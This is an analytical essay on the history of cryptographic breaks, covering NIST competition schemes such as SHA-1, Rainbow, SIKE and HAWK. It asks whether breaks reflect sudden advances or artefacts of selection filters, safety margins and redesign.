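We can learn very little about the failure rate from one failure in nine. If the nine were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval would run from below 1% to 48%. For the same reason, Bernstein declined to draw any conclusion from SIKE, one of the very few schemes NIST had picked.

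### Frequency, size and surprise

The filter makes later breaks less frequent. In the made-up example, attackers would break about 20 of the 100 schemes in the first year if people used them without review. Of the 68 that pass the review, attackers break about seven in the first year of use. The real pool shows a steeper decline. Cryptanalysts broke 30% of the 69 submissions in about a year, then 25% of the survivors over nearly five years, or some 5% a year. Some of this decline may reflect attackers' waning interest in the rejected schemes, but we should expect the filter to produce a decline.

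The selected schemes still have hidden flaws, however, and the rate at which people find them can change. If the discovery rate in the example rose tenfold on the day of selection, people would find nearly all of the 18 remaining flaws within a year, instead of only seven of them. That would be a real acceleration in cryptanalysis, and the attacks on HAWK suggest that one could be happening. Anthropic found its attack in about 60 hours of work by an AI model. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026) reports that another team, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6, independently attacked HAWK by a different mathematical route. Anthropic expects that AI models will soon find important weaknesses in ciphers that have received too little scrutiny.

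The filter doesn't determine how large a break will be. A scheme passes whether its best known attack exceeds the security target by one bit or by a hundred, and the next attack may take slightly less work than the target or run in seconds. LOCKER and Rainbow, for example, both passed the filter, but the attacks that later broke them require enormously different amounts of computation. To measure the size of a break, we need to know how much computation the attacks take.

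The filter matters most for how surprising a break is. A user who takes a clean record at face value puts the chance of a flaw near zero, but in the example it is 27%. Much of the surprise at a break comes from this mistake, and knowing the failure rate of earlier groups would reduce it. Someone in 2024 could have used Bernstein's table to estimate that a scheme that had just come through a round of NIST's review had about a one-in-three chance of being broken within five years, with a wide margin of error.

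How surprised people should be when a scheme fails after a long clean record depends partly on how much flaws vary in how hard they are to find. Suppose one of the 68 schemes has gone five more years without a break. If every flaw is found at a rate of 0.5 a year, the chance that this scheme is flawed has dropped to 3%, and a break would be a shock. If half of the original flaws were the slow kind, found at a rate of 0.1 a year, the chance is still about 20%. Both versions start with the same share of flawed schemes and the same average rate. Nobody knows how the difficulty of finding real flaws varies, so it is unclear precisely how much reassurance five years without a break should give.

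How surprising the attack on HAWK seemed depended on the observer. *On AI & Cryptanalysis* (2026), a set of slides, records that many people saw HAWK as the successor to Falcon, one of the lattice signature schemes NIST had chosen earlier. Specialists had more warning. In 2024 NIST had asked researchers to examine HAWK's assumptions more deeply. The scheme's security depended partly on nobody being able to find a certain hidden symmetry in its lattice, and Anthropic notes that earlier work had proved that finding one efficiently would permit an attack. Straznickas and Weis (2026), who wrote up the attack for Anthropic, got from the symmetry to the key using a method by van Gent and Pulles, the second of whom helped design HAWK.

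In June 2026, about a month before the attack became public, *Cryptanalysis of HAWK* (Nelson, Limbrey et al., 2026) described an algorithm that seemed to recover HAWK's keys in polynomial time if four unproven assumptions were true. Nelson and colleagues were careful not to say that HAWK was broken, and within days they acknowledged that one of the assumptions was not enough and that the algorithm was probably slower than polynomial time. Someone following these papers would still have had good reason to think the chance of a break was well above zero.

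Cloudflare recalls that cryptographers were already concerned about the extra information SIKE published alongside its keys, which the eventual attack exploited. Because of those concerns, NIST had put SIKE through another round of evaluation instead of standardizing it. The break was no less severe, but NIST had to some extent responded to a warning before there was an attack.

### Weaknesses that never reach users

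Step 3 of the argument concerns schemes that people use. The record doesn't support extending it to the claim that every hidden weakness must eventually appear as a sudden fall. Of the 33 submissions that Bernstein lists as broken, 21 were broken during the first round, before NIST had selected anything. The other 12 were broken later in the competition or after NIST had dropped them. None became a NIST standard, so these weaknesses never appeared to anyone who used only the standards.

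Review can also be very fast. Apon (2023), in *Battle Report (first 30 hours, Add'l Sigs Round 1)*, was collecting attacks on the 40 new signature schemes a little over a day after they became public. One of the attacks allowed an efficient forgery against ALTEQ. In the same discussion, the cryptographer Ward Beullens argued that eliminating ALTEQ would be harsh. The software did not check that certain matrices in a signature were invertible, but the written specification implied that they had to be, and adding the check would take little extra work. He also said he could imagine the problem going unnoticed for much longer.

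If the missing check in ALTEQ had gone unnoticed until people had adopted the scheme, it might have caused an alarming failure in a trusted system. Instead, somebody noticed it within hours and pointed it out on a mailing list. The weakness was the same size either way, so how sudden it looks depends partly on whether it is discovered before or after the scheme is selected. HAWK is a case in between. Its weakness went unnoticed through two rounds of review, and the discovery looked like a jump to people following the competition, but no production system used the scheme, so nobody had to replace anything.

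A weakness that goes unnoticed through years of study may still be discovered gradually. According to Cloudflare, no new attack affected UOV's typical key sizes from 2005 to 2020. An attack in 2020 then removed about 30 bits of security from a version designed to have 128. A new idea published in 2025 reduced UOV's security by only a few bits at first, and later papers that built on it raised the loss to about 15 bits. Each time, slightly larger keys were enough to restore the security level.

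## How redesign and safety margins remove the small steps

Larger keys made up for each of UOV's losses, so the verdict on it never changed. While a scheme is still a proposal, its designers can often respond to a partial attack in a similar way, with a longer key, a few more rounds or a patch to the part that the attack exploited. The attackers have made real progress, but the scheme that people go on to use is about as safe as before. In most other records of progress, the target stays fixed, as the width of the Atlantic did while aircraft were getting further across it.

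The safety margin is the distance between the best known attack and the security target. For ciphers built from rounds, *Too Much Crypto* (Aumasson, 2020) defines it as the number of rounds in the specification minus the number known to be too few. A single advance smaller than the margin does not break the cipher, and a redesign can then restore the margin. The advances that still cause breaks therefore tend to be large, even if large advances are rare.

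### A model with two sizes of step

A made-up example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose nine in ten improvements to the best attack on a scheme reduce the work it requires by 2 bits, one in ten reduces it by 40 bits, and they arrive in random order. The scheme starts with a 20-bit margin and counts as broken once the work required falls strictly below the target.

Dividing advances into small and large is a simplification, but it has some basis. Aumasson observes that cryptanalysts tend to improve existing techniques by small amounts, and that major gains come from new types of attack.

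If the designers never change the scheme, ten small steps reduce the work an attack requires to the target level, and an eleventh breaks the scheme. A large step among the first eleven breaks it at once, because 40 bits is twice the whole margin. A small step therefore causes the break only if the first eleven steps are all small, which has probability 0.9^11, or about 31%. Large steps cause the other 69%.

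If the designers restore the 20-bit margin after every small step, the small steps can't add up to a break. One step in ten is large, but large steps cause 69% of the breaks without redesign and 100% with it. The attackers are equally productive in both cases.

Someone who learned about cryptanalysis only from the breaks would greatly overestimate the size of a typical advance. In the example, the average advance saves 5.8 bits, but the average advance that breaks a scheme saves 28 bits without repair and 40 bits with repair.

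Repair also makes breaks rarer. The average scheme survives until the tenth advance, compared with about the seventh without repair. On these numbers, however, repair hardly changes how badly a scheme fails, since the attack ends up about 20 bits below the target on average in both cases. Without repair, some schemes miss the target by only 2 bits, while others miss it by much more because small steps had already used up part of the margin.

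### Length-biased sampling

Without repair, the example is close to a statistical effect called length-biased sampling, or the inspection paradox. In the usual illustration, half the gaps between buses last 5 minutes and half last 15. The long gaps take up three-quarters of the day, so three in four passengers who turn up at random arrive during one. Their average wait across all gaps is 6 minutes 15 seconds, which is longer than half the average gap of 10 minutes.

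*The inspection paradox in stochastic resetting* (2021) explains that the chance of arriving in a particular gap is proportional to the gap's length. Allen Downey, who writes about statistics, treats this proportionality as the defining feature of the inspection paradox, whether the items differ in duration, size or something similar. *Size bias, sampling, the waiting time paradox, and infinite divisibility* (2010) gives the example of a dart, which is twice as likely to land in an interval of length two as in one of length one.

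To apply this to codebreaking, lay all the advances end to end along a line marked in bits. The security target is a point on the line, and the advance that carries the attack past that point breaks the scheme. Large steps are a tenth of the advances, but they cover most of the line:

(0.1 × 40) / (0.1 × 40 + 0.9 × 2) = 4 / 5.8 ≈ 69%

This matches the earlier 69% partly by luck. The rule assumes that the target falls at a random place among the steps, just as the passenger arrives at a random time. *Size bias for one and all* (2013) derives the rule as a limit, and a margin half as long as a large step is far from that limit. Large steps would cause 47% of the breaks with a 10-bit margin and 88% with a 38-bit margin.

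Repair excludes small steps more completely than length bias does. Under length bias, a 4-bit step is twice as likely as a 2-bit step to be the one that breaks the scheme. If designers restore a 20-bit margin after every advance, neither step can break it, because only a single step larger than the margin can.

Repairs can hide small steps even from people who record how much work an attack takes, rather than just whether the scheme is broken. Suppose there is one advance a year and the first several are small. If people measure attacks on the original version of the scheme, the work required falls by 2 bits a year, and a later 40-bit step counts as a discontinuity of 19 years by AI Impacts' formula. If they measure attacks on the current version, the work required returns to 20 bits above the target after each repair, so the earlier rate of progress appears to be zero and the formula breaks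 down. To recover the trend, somebody would have to work out what each new attack does to the original version, which few people have any reason to do.

### Thin and thick margins

The size of the margin greatly affects the result. The table uses the same two step sizes, and "full repair" means that the designers restore the margin after any advance that doesn't break the scheme.

| Safety margin | Breaks caused by large steps, no repair | Breaks caused by large steps, full repair |
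|---|---|---|
| 1 bit | 10% | 10% |
| 2 bits | 19% | 100% |
| 8 bits | 41% | 100% |
| 20 bits | 69% | 100% |
| 100 bits | 67% | no breaks |

With a 1-bit margin, the first advance of any size breaks the scheme, so the breaks are a fair sample of the advances. With 2 bits and no repair, small steps cause 81% of the breaks. With 2 bits and full repair, the scheme survives a small step only because the work an attack needs is then exactly at the target, and no real estimate is that precise. With 100 bits and full repair, no single step is big enough to break the scheme, so it is never broken.

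Keccak, the hash function that NIST chose as SHA-3, has a large safety margin. It had 18 rounds when its designers submitted it, and they raised the number to 24 after other researchers described a way to tell the 18-round version from a random function. *6 years after too much crypto* (Aumasson, 2025) reports that this attack has a complexity of 2^1024, far beyond any conceivable computer, and that no practical attack gets past five rounds. Aumasson thinks the designers may have added the rounds to stop rivals from claiming that Keccak was imperfect.

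ChaCha20 is a cipher with 20 rounds. According to Aumasson, the work needed to attack a seven-round version fell from 2^238 to 2^148 in the years after his first paper, and nobody had published an attack on eight rounds by November 2025. The 90-bit reduction is more than twice the large step in the example, but the full cipher is still considered secure.

The "no breaks" entry still understates the risk, because it depends on my 40-bit cap on the steps, and real advances have no such cap. SIKE's designers intended its largest version to withstand 2^256 operations, but researchers recovered a secret key for it in 11 seconds. Extra key length helps only against attacks that become much slower as keys grow.

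### Speed and the edge of the best attack

Safety margins take time and space, and designers are under pressure to save both. In *Cryptographic competitions*, Bernstein (2024) points out that a contest for speed tends to select the weakest schemes. For example, RSA is faster with 512-bit keys than with 1,024-bit keys, but attackers can break it at 512 bits. Organizers usually respond by setting a minimum level of security. A designer who cares only about speed will then choose a version that barely meets it.

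In the contest that produced AES, for example, the runner-up, Serpent, had 32 rounds, when one estimate put the minimum needed for security at 17. The winner, Rijndael, had ten, against an estimated minimum of eight. NIST called Rijndael's margin "adequate" and Serpent's "high", and its only criticisms of Serpent concerned performance. A few years later, the European stream cipher contest eSTREAM chose a 12-round version of Bernstein's Salsa20, although he recommended 20 rounds.

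Designers who trim their safety margins too much can also lose. Bernstein describes a long history of competitions eliminating entries because their parameters were slightly too small, even when larger parameters would have been fast enough to compete. Later entrants learn from both kinds of failure, and he thinks this keeps most margins within a narrow range. So we should expect many margins to be thin but rarely zero.

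Kyber-512 had an estimated margin of 8 bits. In the example, small steps cause 59% of the breaks if the margin is 8 bits and nobody repairs the scheme. The record of breaks would then be much less misleading about the size of a typical advance, but breaks would be more frequent.

EMBLEM is the best real example of a narrow miss. Bernstein lists it as broken by about 7 bits, but nobody had devised an attack on EMBLEM in particular. It fell to the generic attack on lattices, the same one that cryptanalysts use to estimate the strength of its rivals. A rough count of that attack's iterations gives 2^76 for the smallest version of EMBLEM, 2^113 for the smallest original version of Kyber and 2^141 for Frodo, a slower and more cautious design. (Each iteration takes many gates, so these numbers are lower than the gate counts for the same schemes.)

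A small improvement in the generic attack weakens all three schemes, but it pushes a scheme below its security target only if the scheme was already close to it. We don't know which improvement pushed EMBLEM below its target, or whether the scheme's smallest version was ever above it. EMBLEM is therefore better evidence of a thin safety margin than of a small advance that broke a sound scheme.

EMBLEM is also an exception. Bernstein's graph of attack difficulty gives unbroken schemes a score of 128 bits, and EMBLEM is the only one of the 33 broken submissions that scores less than 30 bits below that. The next closest, LEDAkem and LEDApkc, are 31 bits below. If small steps often broke schemes, we would expect more of the broken ones to score just under 128 bits.

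Part of this gap comes from Bernstein's rule of counting unclear cases as unbroken, which removes many of the cases closest to the threshold. For example, an attack on the signature scheme HiMQ-3 takes about 2^110 field operations, but it isn't clear whether that is less computation than an AES-128 key search, so HiMQ-3 stays on the unbroken list. If known lattice attacks have already broken other submissions, as he warns they might have, most of those would presumably be narrow misses too.

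### When a patched scheme counts as a new one

Picnic, a signature scheme built around a cipher called LowMC, went through this process more than once. The 2018 attack on the original version exploited how its signing algorithm used a pseudorandom generator, the component that expands a short secret into a long string of random-looking bits. At its most efficient, the attack removed 64 of the 128 bits of security that the designers had claimed. But the flaw was confined to one component, and the designers fixed it in the next version.

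NIST selected the patched version of Picnic for the second round of its competition. Bernstein left this version and one other redesigned entry out of his count, which includes the original Picnic as broken. This is a reasonable way to measure how often specifications fail, but someone who followed the name "Picnic" would see a single scheme that stayed in the competition and had no known break when NIST selected it.

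Designers patched schemes in much the same way during eSTREAM. Bernstein's *Notes on the ECRYPT Stream Cipher Project (eSTREAM)* marks 20 ciphers or versions of ciphers as "withdrawn", and most of them have a successor with its own entry. One of the withdrawn versions is the original Grain, which had an 80-bit key. After researchers found an attack that recovered the key in 2^44 operations, Grain's designers changed its output function and told people to disregard the old version. The new version has its own entry, with an estimated security of 79 bits.

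Patches don't always work. The designers of the cipher ABC replaced it twice after attacks, and other researchers then broke the third version. Designers also sometimes repair a scheme that may not have needed it. Achterbahn's designers withdrew their first version because of an attack that Bernstein considered slower than an ordinary key search on a machine of the same size.

The attacks on Picnic and Grain saved 64 and 36 bits, and redesign removed even these large steps from the records of the schemes that continued. In the example, I assumed that designers can recover from any small step but from none larger than the margin. In practice, the size of the loss may matter less than whether designers can replace the flawed part. A record of breaks that tracks schemes by name will miss some large advances as well as small ones, so repair can make cryptanalysis look less eventful than it is,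 as well as more abrupt. Repair is not always worthwhile, however. HAWK's keys would have had to double in size, and its designers withdrew it.

Picnic's designers later made a faster version, Picnic3. It changed the settings of LowMC, among other things, and signed about 8 to 14 times as fast as its predecessor. In 2021 the cryptanalyst Itai Dinur published an attack on the smallest version of Picnic3 that took 2^130 bit operations. Ignoring memory, that is 13 bits below NIST's target of 2^143. But the attack also needed 2^112 bits of memory, more than 100 billion times the capacity of all the hard drives shipped in 2016.

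In *ROUND 3 OFFICIAL COMMENT*, posted to NIST's mailing list, Bernstein (2021) argued against penalizing Picnic for this. He calculated that accessing so much memory would raise the work needed to attack the middle-sized version from 2^188 to at least 2^241 operations, about 34 bits above the target for that size. He was more worried that Picnic combined so many new components and that somebody might improve the attack.

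The Picnic team also doubted that the attack required less computation than a key search, but said there was no generally accepted way to settle the matter. They nevertheless planned to offer the older LowMC settings again. Signatures would be about 1.1 times as large and take twice as long to create, but cryptanalysts understood this version of the cipher better. Dinur's advance thus led to a redesign without establishing a clear break, so a list of verdicts would leave it out.

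### Schemes that are hard to change

One objection is that most of this repair took place before anyone depended on the schemes. Adding a round to a cipher is much harder when it is already built into billions of chips. If designers can't repair a scheme once it is in use, small steps against it will accumulate.

AES-128 still has ten rounds, although cryptanalysts have attacked seven. Aumasson quotes the security expert Bruce Schneier, who in 2009 wanted NIST to increase the number to 16. Schneier's rule was that if attackers can break n rounds of a cipher, it should have two or three times as many. Aumasson argued for nine rounds because he thought the margin was already larger than necessary. Neither proposal changed the standard, and Aumasson doesn't expect the standards bodies to revise the number.

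Older standards stayed in use longer than their sponsors intended. In 1977 the US standards agency called DES, a cipher with a 56-bit key, satisfactory for the next 10 to 15 years, but it didn't withdraw the standard until 2005. Bernstein notes that two critics, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, had proposed a longer key before DES became a standard, and that manufacturers objected because the change might delay their chips by a year or two.

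MD5, a hash function from 1992, fits the objection better because its weakness was structural. Its designer conjectured that finding two inputs with the same output, called a collision, would take 2^64 operations. Cryptanalysts published warnings about MD5, but nobody publicly disproved the conjecture for 12 years. Some systems still accepted MD5 after that, and the Flame malware was exploiting its collisions by 2010. SHA-1, another widely used hash function, also weakened in steps while people relied on it.

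For schemes like these, the version of the example without repair is the better guide, and in that version large steps cause 69% of the breaks instead of 100%. But repair has most of its effect even when it is slow or unreliable. With a 20-bit margin, small steps break the scheme only if eleven of them arrive without a repair in between. If each small step has a one in four chance of prompting designers to restore the margin before the next advance, large steps still cause about 94% of the breaks. If the chance is one in ten, they cause 81%.

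Whether designers fix a scheme before it is broken depends on how fast they make repairs compared with how fast attacks improve. If the eleventh small advance would break the scheme and advances come once a year, designers have ten years to act after the first. If advances come once a month, they have ten months, which is much less time than most organizations need to replace a scheme.

Users sometimes act well before a practical attack exists. BN256 is an elliptic curve that some systems use for advanced signatures and proofs. When researchers lowered its estimated security from 128 bits to about 100, Cloudflare and the cryptocurrency Zcash moved to a stronger curve, although they acknowledged that there was no practical danger. According to Aumasson, Zcash's new curve later turned out to fall short of 128 bits as well.

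Progress is easier to measure when nobody can change the scheme, because all the attack complexities that researchers publish over the years refer to the same specification. Anyone who looks them up can see the small steps.

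## Whether the jumps remain when attack cost is measured

If the jumps in step 3 of the argument come only from the yes-or-no verdict, they should shrink or vanish when we plot attack cost instead. SIKE's break is too severe to vanish, but it is only one case. Even when an attack's final cost is far below the target, the cost may have fallen in several steps.

### How far below the target the breaks ended up

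For each broken submission to NIST's earlier competition, Bernstein records either that somebody demonstrated the attack or how much work it is estimated to take. Counting the entries in his tables gives this:

| When broken | Demonstrated | Estimated only | Range of estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| During round 1 | 14 | 7 | 2^35 to 2^121 |
| After round 1 | 6 | 6 | 2^70 to 2^97 |
| Total | 20 | 13 | 2^35 to 2^121 |

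The lowest estimate is for an encryption scheme called Lepton, and the highest is for EMBLEM, the near miss. No other estimate is above 2^97.

Of the 48 schemes that were unbroken after the first round, six had a demonstrated break within about five years. That is one in eight, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5% to 25% if we treat the schemes as independent.

The 12 later breaks weren't independent. One paper broke the four rank-based schemes and two others broke two schemes each, so the 12 breaks come from only seven lines of attack. Researchers demonstrated five of those seven, so the later attacks look milder when counted by scheme than when counted by line of attack.

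Some of the breaks also had little to do with the hard problem the scheme relied on. The attack on BIG QUAKE and Round2 exploited hash functions that the designers had reused for different purposes. It recovered the message key from the ciphertext and public key about as fast as the rightful owner could. Another researcher broke NTS-KEM by submitting doctored ciphertexts for decryption, an attack its designers had said it could withstand. If we set these three aside as faults in the construction, LUOV, Rainbow and SIKE remain, or three schemes out of 48. Including SIKE is debatable, because the attack relied on extra data that its designers chose to publish.

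The tally shows how many operations each attack takes but not how many the previous best attack took, which Bernstein didn't record. A scheme whose best attack takes 2^70 operations could have lost 60 bits of security at once or three bits a year for 20 years. To tell these apart, we need the history of individual schemes.

### SHA-1 and the collision that everyone expected

SHA-1, the hash function that NIST published in 1995, turns a message of any length into a 160-bit fingerprint. For ten years, the fastest known way to find a collision, two messages with the same fingerprint, was to hash about 2^80 messages and look for a match. In February 2005, Xiaoyun Wang, Yiqun Lisa Yin and Hongbo Yu announced an attack that needed about 2^69 hash computations.

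SHA-1 mixes each block of a message in 80 steps. Wang's team looked for pairs of messages with small, carefully placed differences that disturb the calculation but cancel out by the end. Most pairs fail, so the attacker has to try a great many. The skill lies in finding a pattern of differences that cancels often enough to beat a blind search.

That August, Wang and two other colleagues announced an improvement to 2^63, though they never published it in full. A different team claimed 2^52 in 2009 but withdrew the claim after finding a mistake. In 2013 Marc Stevens, of the Dutch research institute CWI, estimated the work at around 2^61. In February 2017 a team from CWI and Google produced the first actual collision. It took work equivalent to about 2^63 SHA-1 computations, or some 6,500 years on one ordinary processor plus 100 years on one graphics processor.

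The 2017 collision made headlines, but it took almost exactly the number of operations Wang had announced 12 years earlier, so a graph of the operations needed for an attack shows no jump that year. In the meantime, computing had become much cheaper, and the team had done a lot of careful engineering to turn estimates into a working attack.

Collisions for weakened versions of SHA-1 show a similar pattern. Researchers found one for 58 of the 80 steps in 2005, then for 64 in 2006, 70 in 2007, 73 in 2010 and 75 in 2011, an average gain of nearly three steps a year. The last five steps took more than five years, so the full collision arrived a little behind the trend, and AI Impacts' formula gives a discontinuity of zero.

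The fall to 2^69 in February 2005 is different because it removed 11 bits at once, after a decade in which nobody had improved on blind search. Specialists had some warning, since Wang had found collisions in MD5 and several other hash functions six months before, and SHA-1 has a related design. But nobody could have predicted the fall from SHA-1's own earlier attack costs.

The attack cost for SHA-1 had another large fall that hardly shows in a list of verdicts. In an ordinary collision, the attacker has little control over how the two messages begin. In a chosen-prefix collision, the attacker chooses a different beginning for each message, such as two identity certificates with different names, which makes it far more useful for forgery. In 2013 Stevens estimated that this would take about 2^77 operations. Gaëtan Leurent and Thomas Peyrin lowered the estimate to between 2^67 and 2^69 in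 2019, and in January 2020 they reported an actual chosen-prefix collision, which took about 2^63.4 operations and occupied 900 graphics cards for two months. Most of the 14-bit fall came in the 2019 paper, when SHA-1 had already counted as broken for 14 years.

Users of SHA-1 had time to act. In 2006 NIST told US federal agencies to stop using it for digital signatures after 2010, and that deadline came seven years before anyone published a collision. Progress on attacks hasn't entirely stopped. In July 2026 Anthropic reported a preliminary AI-made improvement to an attack on SHA-1 that reduces its cost by less than a factor of ten, or about three bits.

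### Rainbow lost 20 bits and then 58

Jintai Ding and Dieter Schmidt proposed Rainbow in 2005. Its public key is a system of quadratic equations in about a hundred unknowns. To forge a signature, an attacker has to solve the system, and solving such systems is very hard in general. The signer can do it easily by using secret sets of inputs, arranged in two layers, on which the equations become simple.

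Rainbow's designers chose larger parameters in response to attacks in 2006 and 2008. In October 2020 Ward Beullens found two new attacks. The better one reduced the estimated work needed to recover the key from about 2^147 to 2^127 for the smallest version then in NIST's competition. NIST's target was 2^143 gates, so that version went from four bits above the target to 16 below it. Rainbow nevertheless remained one of three finalists for a signature standard.

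In February 2022 Beullens published the attack that finally broke the scheme. An attacker who finds even one input in the innermost hidden set learns most of the secret. Beullens noticed that a correct random guess, which happens about one time in 16 for the smallest version, lets the attacker look for such an input in a much smaller system of equations. The estimated work fell from 2^127 to about 2^69. The 53-hour laptop run was against the slightly smaller version from the previous round, whose parameters also seem to match the original 2017 submission.

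A list that records only whether a scheme is broken misrepresents this history. On the strict definition, Rainbow's smallest version was already broken in 2020, by a 20-bit advance that most users never heard about. The 58-bit advance of 2022 would not change its entry on the list, although it turned a theoretical break into one that anyone could carry out over a weekend.

The 2020 attack was a useful warning, 16 months ahead, that the layers were weaker than they looked, but it was a poor guide to the size of the drop in 2022. If we spread the 20 bits lost in 2020 over the 15 years since Ding and Schmidt proposed the scheme, the earlier rate is 1.3 bits a year, and the 2022 drop is a discontinuity of 42 years. If we count the same 20 bits as one year's progress, the discontinuity is less than two years. Two data points are too few to settle which rate is right.

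The fall in attack cost also depended on key size. For Rainbow's two larger versions, the 2022 attacks reduced the work by only around 20 bits and were still far from practical.

### SIKE looked safer every year

In SIKE, each person starts from the same elliptic curve and takes a secret walk through a huge network of related curves. They publish the curve where they end up, and an attacker has to work out the route to get the key. David Jao and Luca De Feo proposed the underlying key exchange, SIDH, in 2011.

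The best known attack on the key exchange as specified was a generic search for the route from both ends, and its estimated cost, if anything, went up. Bernstein notes that a comment on SIKE in the first round of NIST's competition reviewed reasons to think that its designers were underestimating the cost of attacks. The designers took advantage of this in 2019 by adding a smaller version, SIKEp434, for the lowest security level. Someone who plotted the attack cost would have seen a flat or slightly rising line and concluded that SIKE was secure.

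Attacks on altered versions were more useful warnings. The exchange also requires each person to publish where their secret walk sends certain points on the starting curve. In 2016 four researchers showed that if someone reuses a key, an attacker can recover it bit by bit by sending them doctored versions of these points. SIKE already included a defence against this. In 2017 Christophe Petit used the points to recover keys when the two people's walks had very unequal lengths, and in 2021 a larger team extended his method. None of these attacks threatened SIKE's actual parameters, and it was reasonable to say so. But they all exploited the extra points, which the generic search did not use.

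In July 2022 Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru found a way to attack SIKE using the published points. Their attack relies on a "glue-and-split" theorem by the mathematician Ernst Kani, according to the abstract reproduced in Schneier on Security's *SIKE Broken* (2022). Roughly, the attacker guesses a small part of the secret walk, uses the points to glue two curves into a more complicated object, and checks whether the object splits apart again, which happens only if the guess is right. The attacker can therefore confirm the walk a few steps at a time instead of guessing all of it at once.

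The first program recovered a SIKEp434 key in about an hour on a single core, and an improved version took the ten minutes that Bernstein quotes. Even if that core ran as fast as the billion-keys-a-second machine from earlier, ten minutes is only about 2^54 gates, or 89 bits below the target. The first program took around 20 hours to break SIKEp751, the largest parameter set, and by 2023 other researchers had reduced this to 11 seconds. This further saving of nearly 13 bits, more than SHA-1 lost in February 2005, did not change anybody's verdict on SIKE.

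The fall in SIKE's attack cost was real, and so large that it would be hard to plot it in a way that looks gradual. Kani's theorem had been public since 1997, but nobody had published its connection to SIKE, and finding that connection was the hard part. Some readers of Schneier on Security asked why NIST's experts hadn't known that the scheme was flawed, which seems unfair to the experts. However, Luciano Maino and Chloe Martindale independently discovered a similar attack at nearly the same time, which suggests that the earlier work on the extra points had brought several people close to the answer.

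### HAWK and the missing symmetry

HAWK's history is short and unusually well documented. The public key describes a lattice, and the secret key is a convenient set of directions in it. Until July 2026, the best known way to recover the secret key was to apply the general method for finding short vectors to the whole lattice. For HAWK-512, the smallest version meant for real use, the designers estimated that this would take 2^150 gates, seven bits above the target.

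The warnings came from the study of symmetries. In 2024 a team led by Luo found a symmetry that invalidated a hardness assumption behind HAWK's security proof. The symmetry didn't help anyone recover a key, and van Gent and Pulles recount that HAWK's designers amended the assumption to allow for it. But in May 2025, in their paper *HAWK*, van Gent and Pulles proved that an attacker who knew any further symmetry could find the key in a lattice of at most half the size. They stated that HAWK would then lose half its bits of security. Nobody knew whether an attacker could find such a symmetry.

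In its May 2026 report, NIST encouraged more work on the question. As Straznickas and Weis point out in *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*, NIST also said that the earlier techniques "currently appear inapplicable" to the number system HAWK uses.

The algorithm by Nelson and colleagues appeared a month later and turned out to be a false alarm. Saarinen (2026), in *HAWK "Guessing Game" is not Polynomial-Time*, tested it by writing a working version with the help of AI models. It succeeded in 17 of 2,467 tries on a toy lattice with n = 8 and failed all 51 tries with n = 16. Saarinen (2026), in *On AI & Cryptanalysis*, explains that the claimed running time would let the number of tries grow about eightfold each time n doubles, but the quantity that seemed to govern the number of tries grew about 360-fold. A graph of attack cost that included every claim would have dropped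 sharply on 25 June and recovered by 5 July.

The real fall in attack cost came on 28 July. The number system behind HAWK has several mirror symmetries, and earlier attacks on this kind of problem had used only the most familiar one, complex conjugation. Anthropic's AI model tried another, which reverses the sign of the number that generates the system. Comparing the secret directions with their mirror image gives a shortest vector in a new lattice, which has half as many dimensions as the original. Anyone can compute this lattice from the public key, so an attacker can search for the vector without knowing the secret. Once the attacker has found it, the method of van Gent and Pulles recovers the secret key.

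Anthropic had several copies of the model working together. The idea was nearly lost when one copy dismissed it as infeasible, but another later made it work.

| Version | Best attack before | Proven cost of the new attack | Heuristic estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256 (challenge) | 2^64 | n/a | 2^38 |
| HAWK-512 | 2^150 | 2^108 | 2^81 |
| HAWK-1024 | 2^288 | 2^182 | 2^147 |

The figures for HAWK-256 use a rougher unit than gates. Straznickas and Weis report that the work for one run of the central search falls from 2^62 to 2^38 in that unit and from 2^74 to 2^52 in gates, so the reduction is between 22 and 26 bits depending on how we count. The Hacker News reports an expected time of three hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server, or about 15 days on one core. Nobody has run the attack on the larger versions.

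For HAWK-512, the proven figure of 2^108 is cautious because it allows for up to 2^22 runs of the central search. Far fewer should be enough in practice, and the cost would be about 2^81 by the designers' own method of estimating, a drop of 69 bits instead of 42.

HAWK had a thin margin, so an advance of eight bits would have been enough to change the verdict on HAWK-512. The actual advance was at least five times that size, so the threshold explains very little of the jump, as with SIKE. But the attack on HAWK is still exponential, so its designers could respond with larger keys, which multiply the attack's cost. SIKE's designers didn't have that option, because even their largest version was broken in seconds.

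On 30 July, two days after Anthropic's announcement, Mureau and Pellet-Mary (2026) submitted *Dimension Reduction for SVP in Hawk*, which describes a different, weaker attack. It reduces the search to three-quarters of the size that earlier proofs had required, while Anthropic's reduces it to half. The weaker attack follows from a result that Pellet-Mary and others had presented in 2025.

The order in which people publish attacks can make progress look more or less sudden, even on a graph of attack cost. Suppose the weaker attack on HAWK-512 had come out first. The designers expected an attacker to search in 452 dimensions. The weaker method needs 385, and Anthropic's needs 257. By a standard rule of thumb, each dimension adds 0.292 bits to the cost of a search, so the three searches cost about 2^132, 2^112 and 2^75. HAWK's security would have fallen by 20 bits and then by another 37, instead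 of by 57 at once. With a year between the two papers, the decline might have looked steady.

### How many years of progress each fall was worth

AI Impacts' formula requires an earlier rate of progress to convert these falls into years, but for three of the four schemes the cost of the best attack had barely changed, or had risen, before it fell.

One way around this is to try a range of plausible rates. Attacks on Rainbow improved by an average of 1.3 bits a year up to 2020. The generic attack on lattices improved faster for a while. The improvement that Bernstein cites removed almost ten bits within about two years of the 2021 estimate by Kyber's designers, or nearly five bits a year. The table shows the size of each discontinuity in years, assuming an earlier rate of one, two or five bits a year.

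| Fall in attack cost | Bits lost | Years since previous estimate | At 1 bit a year | At 2 bits a year | At 5 bits a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHA-1, February 2005 | 11 | 10 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Rainbow, February 2022 | 58 | 1.3 | 57 | 28 | 10 |
| SIKEp434, July 2022 | 89 | 3 | 86 | 42 | 15 |
| HAWK-512, July 2026 | 42 | 1.5 | 41 | 20 | 7 |

These figures are rough, and AI Impacts wouldn't score them, because the rates are assumed rather than measured from each scheme's trend. They still show which conclusions depend on the rate. SIKE and Rainbow reach AI Impacts' ten-year threshold for a moderate discontinuity at every rate in the table. HAWK-512 reaches it at the two slower rates. At one bit a year, SIKEp434 comes close to the 100-year threshold for a large discontinuity, and SIKEp751, which lost more than 200 bits, would pass it.

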